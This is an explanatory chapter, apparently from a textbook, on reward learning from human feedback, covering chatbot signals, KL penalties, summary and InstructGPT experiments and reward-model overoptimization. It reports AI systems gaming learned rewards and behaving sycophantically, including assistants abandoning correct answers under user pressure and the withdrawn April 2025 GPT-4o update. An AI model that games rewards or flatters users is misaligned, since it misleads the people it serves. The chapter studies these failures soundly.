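Most of these signals are plausible, but each is easy to misread. If the program counted "ha" wherever it occurred, it also counted "what" and "that" as laughter. The reward for conversation length gives the most credit to the replies nearest the end, including the one that made the person leave. A chatbot can also earn the points for questions and similarity by asking questions and echoing what people write, even if this pleases no one. The other signals come from people, but researchers still wrote the formula for the overall reward.

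### Why a fixed log misleads a chatbot

The researchers wanted to train on the log so that the public wouldn't have to talk to a half-trained chatbot. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible next word, much as the NJFun phone service did for its acts. The estimate is the word's immediate reward plus the highest estimate for any word that could follow, with the second term scaled down so that later rewards count for less. But NJFun chose between at most two acts, while this chatbot chose from 20,000 words and its log covered a tiny fraction of the possible sentences.

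Suppose that three possible next words each have a true value of 1, but only the first is common in the log. The network might estimate their values as 1.0, 0.2 and 1.8. The errors cancel out on average, but Q-learning takes the highest estimate, so it uses 1.8. With 20,000 words to choose from, the network nearly always greatly overrates at least one. A chatbot that could talk to people would try that word, get a puzzled response and lower its estimate. A fixed log provides no such correction, and the error spreads to the estimates for earlier words.

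One remedy is to use pessimistic estimates. The team ran the network five times, switching off random parts each time, and used the lowest estimate. Estimates for unfamiliar words vary more between runs, so this lowers them more. On its own, the method made little difference to people's ratings.

KL control, which applies a KL penalty to each word, worked much better. The chatbot tries to maximise the sum of

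$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p_0(a \mid s) - \log p_\theta(a \mid s)$$

over all the words in a conversation. Here $s$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the next word, $r$ is its reward, $p_0$ is the starting chatbot, $p_\theta$ is the chatbot in training, and $c$ sets how much the reward matters. The researchers used $c = 2$. Suppose a word earns a reward of 2, and the new chatbot wants to give it a probability of 0.5. If the starting chatbot gave it 0.2, the total is 1 − 0.92, or about 0.08, so the change is just worthwhile. If the starting chatbot gave it 0.001, the total is 1 − 6.21, or −5.21.

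This keeps the text readable and reduces the problem with the log. Words to which the starting chatbot assigns high probability are more likely to appear in the log, so their estimates are more reliable.

### What the human raters found

Ninety crowd workers talked to the new chatbots and rated them. The three versions with KL control averaged between 2.33 and 2.60 out of 7 for quality, compared with 1.64 to 1.87 for the three without. The difference in the total score, which also covered fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy, was statistically significant.

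Without KL control, the simplest version learned to ask a question in every reply and to use all 30 tokens allowed, producing questions such as "where did you say to me?" The versions with KL control wrote more natural sentences and became polite, supportive and cheerful. Writing this way is a sensible way to get friendly responses, but it doesn't necessarily improve the conversation.

Jaques and colleagues report in a footnote that, compared with the starting chatbot, training increased the reactions they were counting but not people's ratings of quality. They suggest that these reactions don't capture everything that makes a conversation good. KL control therefore prevented most of the damage from reinforcement learning, but there's no evidence that the learning produced a chatbot people thought was better.

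One of their examples shows how this can happen. The version without KL control wrote nonsense that included "you are so good for you", and the person replied, "thanks, i appreciate that." People are polite even to a machine that makes no sense, and a program that measures sentiment would count this reply as a success.

The paper also claims that implicit signals work better than explicit votes. The chatbot trained on sentiment got a higher quality rating than the one trained on votes, 2.47 to 2.14, but the margins of error, about 0.3 to 0.4 on each side, overlap. People also voted so rarely that the chatbot trained on votes had little to learn from. The result supports the narrower claim that a common but indirect signal can be more useful than a direct one that hardly anyone gives.

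### Separate labels for separate qualities

By 2022, developers had much larger dialogue models and had largely gone back to asking people for labels. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google model with up to 137 billion parameters. Crowd workers gave its replies separate yes-or-no labels for being sensible, specific, interesting and safe. Google trained the model both to write replies and to predict these labels. For each message, LaMDA generated several candidates, dropped those with low predicted safety, and ranked the rest, with sensibleness counting three times as much as specificity or interestingness.

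Because sensibleness has the most weight, it is harder for a charming reply that makes no sense to score well. But a reply can be sensible, specific, interesting and false, so Google addressed accuracy separately by training the model to look things up.

In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), Jing Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback on a chatbot that could search the internet. People gave yes-or-no verdicts, wrote comments, and identified what had gone wrong, such as a bad search. The best results came from a model called Director. For each possible next word, Director estimates how likely the word is to come next and how likely it is to belong to a good reply, and it combines the two estimates as it writes. Like LaMDA, it can learn from bad replies without imitating them. The people who judged the replies in these experiments were paid, unlike most chatbot users.

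### Reactions to today's assistants

Assistants based on large language models have far more conversations to learn from than any of these experiments had. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in WildChat and LMSYS, two public collections of conversations with such assistants. They tested whether it helps to use what the user said, such as a request for clarification, and not just whether the reaction was positive or negative. It helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written for testing, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

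That is less encouraging than the film experiment, where comments were clearly useful, but the people commenting there knew the right answer and had been told to give feedback. A real user who asks for clarification may have received a bad answer, asked a vague question or become curious about something new. Other recent work tries to be more selective. *DRIFT* (2025) focuses on dissatisfaction, and *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes learning selectively from users' interactions.

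Some reactions never appear in the text. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowd workers as they read an assistant's responses, and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. With this information, a reward model predicted the workers' preferences 64% of the time, compared with 55% from the text alone. When the researchers used the signals to train eight language models with DPO, the improvement in response quality nearly tripled, though it may still be small. The workers had agreed to be recorded, which many users of a commercial assistant might refuse.

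Better measurements of this kind would still only show what a person likes. Pleasing the person is close to the goal in small talk, though even there Jaques and colleagues found that friendlier reactions didn't mean higher ratings. It is further from the goal when people ask for facts or advice. A patient who asks whether to take some tablets may be relieved by a wrong answer and thank the assistant for it. The patient's reaction would be more informative a week later, when the advice had worked or failed, but by then the conversation is usually over. Training on thanks can also encourage flattery, a fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

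## How did these methods come together in large language models?

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers fine-tuned pretrained language models on human feedback, first to write better summaries and then to follow instructions. The resulting procedure became the standard form of RLHF.

Ziegler and colleagues built their method mostly from parts that were already in use. Translation researchers had trained reward models on people's ratings, and Christiano's team had trained agents using a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The KL penalty came from Natasha Jaques's work, as Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge.

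The main novelty was starting from a pretrained language model, which has already learned to predict the next token in a huge amount of text and so writes fluent English before anyone gives it feedback. Developers can also turn a copy of it into the reward model by replacing its last layer, which outputs a probability for every token, with one that outputs a single score. The reward model then doesn't have to learn English from a few thousand judgements. By contrast, Kreutzer's team had needed 90,000 extra translations to stop their reward model from overfitting to 800 rated ones.

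### A reward learned from 2,500 ratings

One of the first projects dealt with news summaries, where training on ROUGE alone had produced fragments that readers disliked. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) first checked how well ROUGE scores match readers' judgments of individual summaries. It used existing ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 articles. Each article had a human reference summary and summaries from four models, two of them built by Paulus's team. Five crowd workers had rated each summary from −1 to 1.

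ROUGE-L correlated at only 0.27 with the average ratings. The researchers counted a summary as good if it averaged at least 0.5 and was among the top two for its article. Of the summaries that scored as good on ROUGE-L, 39% met that standard.

They then trained a reward model that scores a summary by comparing it with the article, so it needs no reference summary. BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, converted both texts into lists of numbers, and a small network turned these into a score. The dataset was too small to retrain BERT, so they trained only the small network on the ratings. Fitting the ratings directly gave a correlation of 0.49 with readers' judgements, and converting them into pairs for the Bradley–Terry loss gave 0.51. Of the summaries that the better version rated as good, 56% were good according to readers.

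Finally, Böhm's team replaced a summariser's ROUGE reward with the learned reward. Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles.

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Average rating, 1 to 3 | Articles where this version rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

This comparison is more useful than most earlier ones because the two versions differ mainly in their reward and people judged the results, but it is very small. The researchers capped the new version's summaries at 1.2 times the length of the reference, roughly the length of the old version's summaries, so the new version still needed references in a minor way.

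The learned reward affected only which sentences the summariser selected. A separate network, trained by imitation, rephrased them and sometimes got the facts wrong. For example, one article reported that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, was late for a workout. The summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

### Teaching a model to write happier stories

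Ziegler's team at OpenAI worked on the same idea at the same time, but used feedback to train a whole language model. They started with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which had learned to predict text from the web. In the simplest tasks, the model continued a book excerpt by 24 tokens. Labellers chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations in one task and the most vividly descriptive in a second.

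The team also ran a simulation, much as the translation researchers had. They trained a classifier to recognise positive Amazon reviews and used it in place of a person to choose between continuations. After 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores.

The model learned faster from real people's choices. After 5,000 of them, labellers preferred continuations from the model trained to write happier text over the untuned model's 88% of the time. For the model trained to write more descriptive text, the figure was 86%. Another 15,000 choices made no clear difference. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The untuned model had someone ask, "Hello, can I help you?", while the trained one had the constable wave them in, "his eyes twinkling".

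In 77% of cases, labellers also preferred the model trained on human judgments of happiness to one trained on the review classifier. The classifier had learned to recognise what satisfied customers write, which is probably a poor guide to what makes a scene in a novel happy. This is good evidence for asking people about the task itself instead of using a score from a related task.

The KL penalty did much of the work of keeping the stories readable. Without it, a model trained on the classifier produced text such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Since the right strength for the penalty is hard to guess, Ziegler and his co-authors chose how far the policy should drift and let a program adjust the penalty:

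$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}$$

with $e$ kept between −0.2 and 0.2. For the happier stories the target was 10. If the KL divergence reached 15, the gap of 50% would count as 20%, and $\beta$ would rise by 2%. Over 24 tokens, a divergence of 10 means that the new model typically gives each token it chooses about 1.5 times the probability that the old one did.

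### Labellers who preferred copied sentences

Summaries needed more feedback and gave stranger results. The team collected 60,000 labels for each of two collections, Reddit posts and the CNN and Daily Mail articles. They kept collecting labels during training and regularly retrained the reward model. Labellers then compared the finished model's summaries with several alternatives:

| Alternative | Preferred the trained model, Reddit | Preferred the trained model, news |
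|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model had mostly learned to copy, so the third row is not good evidence that it summarised far better than people. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. It was selective about where it copied from, usually skipping openings such as "hi" or "hello", but so was the untuned model.

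Copying text from the source makes it easier for a summary to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each collection, they found that the trained model had made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news ones. The model that imitated human summaries did so in only 8 and 19, because it often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, so by copying, the model had arguably done what they asked.

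Ziegler and colleagues found it worrying that the trained model beat the human summaries so often. Labellers also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human summary 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% of the time on news. Ziegler and colleagues didn't think accuracy could explain either result. They suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copied sentences, which is much quicker than checking whether a summary is accurate and complete. The reward model would then have learned this shortcut. The same pool of labellers also judged the finished models, so the problem wouldn't have shown up in the models' high scores.

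Agreement was poor too. When picking the best of four Reddit summaries, two of the researchers agreed 61% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. Labellers agreed with one another 46% of the time and with a researcher only 38%. That pattern would fit a shared shortcut, although the difference between the last two figures may be due to chance. (The paper's main text describes the 46% as agreement between researchers and labellers, but its appendix shows otherwise.)

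Collecting labels during training made such problems hard to catch. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that worker's choices. A bug in any part of the system also stopped the whole system. The team still thought fresh labels helped with summaries, although the 71% preference reported in their introduction is 64% in their table of results. For later work, they recommended collecting labels in large batches between rounds of training, noting that Li's team had found batches worked about as well in dialogue.

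### A reversed reward

One of the team's bugs shows how much a reward model learns about bad text as well as good. A code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people would like least. This would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the model still wrote natural-sounding English.

The instructions for the happier stories told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model therefore soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop a run, like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to halt a production line.

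### Working more closely with the labellers

In 2020, Stiennon's team, which included several of the same researchers, returned to summaries and this time collected feedback in batches, as Ziegler's team had recommended. They also trained the labellers, paid them by the hour, answered their questions in a chat room and discussed disagreements on video calls.

Labellers first read each summary without the original post and wrote down what they thought it meant, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale, showing which they thought was better and how confident they were. On a sample of comparisons, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73%. This shows the labellers had learned the researchers' idea of a good summary, though other readers might want something different.

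The training data contained about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The models were similar to OpenAI's GPT-3 and had already learned to imitate the summaries that people wrote for their own posts. After training on feedback, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%.

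Part of the improvement came from length, because the new summaries were usually longer and longer summaries can include more of a post. After an adjustment for length, labellers still preferred summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the human ones about 65% of the time. This model also shared slightly fewer word pairs with the posts than the model of the same size trained by imitation, so it hadn't simply learned to copy.

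Stiennon and colleagues also found evidence that the labellers in the earlier project were partly right about news. Their own, better-trained labellers also preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which this preference was strong. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer had assumed that readers would see the headline. In 10, it contained information that wasn't in the article. The reference summaries seem to have been a poor standard for news, so beating them is less suspicious than it looked. On Reddit, however, Stiennon's labellers rated simple copying poorly, which makes the earlier labellers' 97% preference for it hard to defend.

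These results are strong evidence that carefully collected comparisons can improve on imitation, but they don't show that comparisons are the best use of a labeller's time. Collecting the feedback took thousands of hours, and the team couldn't also spend that many hours writing high-quality summaries for a model to imitate. The human summaries they did use came from Reddit users and varied in quality.

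### ROUGE against the reward model

The team also tested how far they could push ROUGE and the reward model before quality fell. They avoided reinforcement learning here and used a simpler method called best-of-N, which generates $N$ summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger $N$ means stronger optimisation, and a formula gives the distance from the original model:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

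Choosing the best of 64 gives a divergence of about 3.2, and the best of 512 gives 5.2. Labellers' ratings peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward model.

ROUGE also became less useful as the models improved. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from the imitating model, but on only about 50% of pairs from the feedback-trained model, which is no better than chance. The reward model agreed with labellers on 62% of the feedback-trained model's pairs. Those summaries were similar enough that the labellers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time.

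A reward model can also fail. The team showed this by training several policies with progressively weaker KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, the summaries improved at first, but then people liked them less while the reward model's scores kept rising. Eventually, the summaries the reward model scored highest tended to be the ones people liked least. One of these policies had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, compared with 18 and 14 for the two final models. It wrote long, odd summaries that still gave a rough idea of the post.

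Some of the reward model's faults were visible without training a policy. The larger of the two reward models scored an original summary above a version with the people swapped 97% of the time, but it favored length too much. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. It also scored a post's title printed twice above the title printed once about 40% of the time.

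### From summaries to instructions

GPT-3 had learned to continue text, which isn't the same as doing what someone asks. Given a request for a list of ideas, it might write more requests, because a page that starts with one request could continue with others. In 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* described how OpenAI used the method from the summary experiments to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which could handle many kinds of requests.

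The training had three stages:

1. Labellers wrote good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers ranked several of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings.
3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty raised its scores from the reward model.

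Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions on OpenAI's website. Labellers wrote the first ones, since few customers had been giving GPT-3 instructions. Over 96% of the text was in English. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, because training a larger one could be unstable.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and the company Scale AI. It chose people who did well on a test of how sensitive they were to different groups' preferences and how well they could spot harmful text. The labellers had to guess what each customer wanted using only the prompt. When labelling training data, they put helpfulness first, even if someone asked for something potentially harmful, but in the final evaluation they put truth and harmlessness first. OpenAI's researchers said the result reflected the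 preferences of these labellers and of the researchers who instructed them, not human values in general.

In the best-known result, labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. GPT-3 may have had the information needed to answer but hadn't learned to respond to requests with answers, so the result doesn't mean that the smaller model had more information.

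Comparisons between models of the same size help show where the improvement came from. Labellers preferred the large InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. That preference fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples of instructions being followed, so prompting explained some of the gap. Labellers also preferred InstructGPT to a model that had gone through only the first stage, in about 73% of comparisons. This result is the most relevant to the case for human feedback, because both models had learned from the same written responses but only InstructGPT had also learned from rankings.

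Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of their labellers and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the new labellers' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on. But OpenAI found all these labellers through the same companies, so they may not have been typical of its customers.

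InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its responses on tasks that should rely only on the text provided, such as summarization, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did no better on two tests of social bias. It also sometimes accepted false assumptions in a question or gave long, hedging answers to simple ones.

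### Written tests covered few of the requests

The researchers also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of existing language tasks with instructions added. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. One reason was that these collections consist mostly of tasks that a program can score, such as classification and questions with known answers. Such tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while about 57% were for brainstorming or open-ended writing. This supports the case for human feedback, at least for OpenAI's customers at the time, because they mostly wanted things that nobody had a good formula for scoring.

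Training on preferences made the model worse at some other tasks. Scores fell on two tests of reading comprehension, on a test of common sense and, ironically, on translation from French to English. OpenAI's researchers called such losses an "alignment tax". Their remedy was to keep training on some of the original web text as well, which adds this term to the usual loss:

$$-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log p_\theta(z)\right]$$

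Here $z$ is a piece of pretraining text, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Adding this text greatly reduced the losses, and labellers liked the responses almost as much as before. Paulus's team had used a similar mixture of reward and imitation in 2017 to keep training on ROUGE from making their summaries worse.

### Human preference data in 2025 and 2026

InstructGPT's reward came entirely from human rankings, but developers now describe preferences as one source of reward among several. When OpenAI explained in 2025 what had gone wrong with a GPT-4o update it had withdrawn, it said its training combines signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's rules for its models, and liked by users.

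The Chinese company DeepSeek used different rewards for different kinds of tasks when training its reasoning model R1, according to its 2025 report. Programs checked answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, while reward models meant to reflect human preferences scored responses to more general requests.

Companies still learn from people's corrections and reactions, as Amazon did for translation and JD.com for shopping in 2026. A language model can also do some of the work of comparing responses. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude uses the company's constitution, a document describing the values and character it wants Claude to have, to create training data that includes rankings of possible responses. People influence those rankings by writing the document, without having to choose between the responses themselves.

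## Does a learned reward solve the problem of specification or move it?

Developers who train on human feedback don't have to write a formula for a good answer, but they still choose the raters, tell them what to look for and decide how long they can spend on each answer. The reward model must then predict from a limited number of judgements how the raters would judge all other answers. A critic could therefore say that developers still specify the reward, only less openly.

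The new specification may even be worse than the old one. A reader can tell from ROUGE's definition that it ignores grammar, but can't list a reward model's faults by reading its billions of parameters. Instructions to labellers have gaps too. Ziegler's team told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and the resulting model copied.

Developers still have to combine learned reward signals by hand. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that choosing the right signals is difficult and that their relative weights shape the finished model's behavior. Setting those weights is the same kind of decision as giving a phone system 20 points for a successful call.

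The objection is right that a learned reward does not remove the problem of specification. The problem matters less if the mistakes in a learned reward are smaller than those in a hand-written one, or easier to find and correct. The reward model may wrongly predict what raters would say, the raters may be wrong themselves, and different raters may want different things.

### How hard can developers push a reward model?

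Stiennon's team saw summaries get worse while the reward model's scores kept rising, but measuring this effect in detail takes a huge number of human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. The researchers used this "gold" model to label the higher-scoring response in each of 100,000 pairs as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a policy against a small reward model and tracked the gold score, which a developer normally cannot see.

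The gold score rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fit the curves well, one for picking the best of $n$ responses and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here KL is the divergence from the starting policy, and $R$ is the gain in the gold score. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the reward model's mistakes offset that improvement. Both values depend on the method, the size of the reward model, and the amount of training data.

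With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the formula for best-of-$n$ gives these results:

| Responses to choose from | KL | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 responses is no better than choosing from six, although the reward model's own score would be much higher. The peak comes at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, which is 2 here, and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is where the maximum occurs.)

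For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4, the peak is at a KL of about 20, with a gain of 1.79, and the gain drops to 0.79 by a KL of 100. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.35 moves the peak to a KL of about 41. A developer would therefore need a very good estimate of $\beta$ to calculate when to stop.

Gao and his co-authors chose the formula for best-of-$n$ after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small changes, because its slope at zero is infinite.

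Larger reward models and more data both delayed the fall in quality, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, while training on the same ones four times didn't. A larger policy started from a higher score and gained less, yet its quality peaked at almost the same KL. The researchers tried only two policy sizes, so this may not hold for much larger models.

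### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in the reward model don't explain the fall in quality. Suppose the model's score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of any increase in the score is then a real gain in quality, so optimizing harder for the score still improves the output.

Quality falls only if the reward model makes worse mistakes on unfamiliar outputs. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are usually better in the training data, so the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the training data, and at that length, adding more doesn't improve them.

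The paper includes sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The small reward model's top choice out of ten was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on that model and 0.48 on the gold one. Its top choice out of a hundred was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 and −0.34. Its top choice out of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55 on the gold model, higher than the sponge, though most people would presumably prefer the sponge. The gold model is itself a reward model used in place of human judges, so the experiment measures how far one model's scores diverge from another's.

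DPO has no separate reward model, but overoptimization still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for length didn't remove the effect and may have made it worse.

### How much optimisation the data can support

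Gao's team found no simple rule for how the curves change with the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

$$\text{best achievable gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL that developers allow. They derive it by treating training as a selection problem. Each possible response has a hidden quality drawn from a bell curve, and the comparisons give clues about which responses are best. If $K$ is small, the policy can't move far enough to use all the clues. If $K$ is larger than about $\log M$, there are no more clues to use, and the extra movement only exploits the reward model's errors.

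The rule implies that $K$ should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much feedback justifies raising $K$ by only about 2.3. It also implies steeply diminishing returns, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by about 40%.

To test this, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. For the smallest model, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the square root of $M$ explained 80.3%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Like Gao's experiment, it used no human labels, and it simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing responses instead of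 training a policy.

### Ways to limit over-optimisation

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) calls the KL penalty a widely adopted remedy. In Gao's experiments, the penalty made the policy stop at a lower KL but did not improve its true quality at any given KL, so it had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. *PIRA* (2025) notes that limiting how far the policy moves often leaves some of the model's potential unused.

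Collecting fresh labels should do more, because it corrects the reward model on the outputs the policy now produces. If developers split training into $k$ rounds and retrain the reward model before each, Gao's formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. In the reinforcement learning example, two rounds would raise the gain at a KL of 20 from 1.79 to 3.03. The researchers derived this prediction but did not test it. It assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round add up. The prediction must fail if the rounds are too short.

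Another remedy is to use several reward models and distrust outputs they disagree on. Suppose three models score the "Severe thunderstorm" translation 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and a rambling one 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5. A developer with only the first reward model would train the policy to ramble. Taking the lowest of the three scores gives 1.9 for the good translation and 0.5 for the rambling one. The method fails if all three models have learned the same mistake, which is likely when they share training data. *PIRA* describes the protection from combining reward models as partial.

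*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists methods that estimate a reward model's uncertainty, retrain it on better data or merge several reward models into one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that developers need to both limit the policy's drift and improve the reward, because optimising less doesn't fix an unreliable reward. The translation experiment by He supports that view, since quality collapsed until the researchers added a simple rule about language and length.

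### Raters who like to be agreed with

Even a reward model that copied the raters perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. Gao and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't capture this problem, because their gold model was right by definition.

One such mistake is to reward sycophancy, which means seeking people's approval in ways that developers don't want. A sycophantic assistant might praise a poor essay because the user wrote it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found this behaviour in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 was the worst, wrongly admitting a mistake on 98% of questions. All five models are now old, and later ones may behave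 differently.

To find out whether human feedback was responsible, the researchers studied 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. From those features, a simple statistical model correctly predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

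Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful responses, and these two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

The team tested that situation with 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 had to choose between a response that agreed with the user and one that corrected them:

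- It scored the agreeable response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time.
- When the correction also explained the user's mistake, it usually won, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable response still scored higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure probably overstates the problem, because a bare correction is also less informative. The agreeable responses were unusually persuasive too, since the researchers picked each one from 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers who saw the fuller corrections mostly preferred them, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. These workers didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up.

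Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses made the assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake, but some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was present before that stage, so imitation must also have contributed. Sharma and colleagues conclude that human preferences are one cause among several, which seems right.

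*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average, with many ties. The biggest differences often came when agreeing with the user was appropriate. The data can still encourage flattery on particular topics or with particular instructions, even though raters don't reward it uniformly.

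### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

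The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

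The update also changed other things, such as how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and didn't report any results from removing the thumbs signal alone. The signal is a likely cause, but we don't know how much of the change in behavior it accounts for.

The failure to catch the problem is better documented. OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company used people's approval both to train the model and to decide whether training had worked, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass.

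This is strong evidence for the objection, since OpenAI chose the signals and their weights. It also shows that people can correct a learned reward. The expert testers noticed the fault without a formula for it. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to give testers' judgements more weight.

### Wrong answers that raters approve

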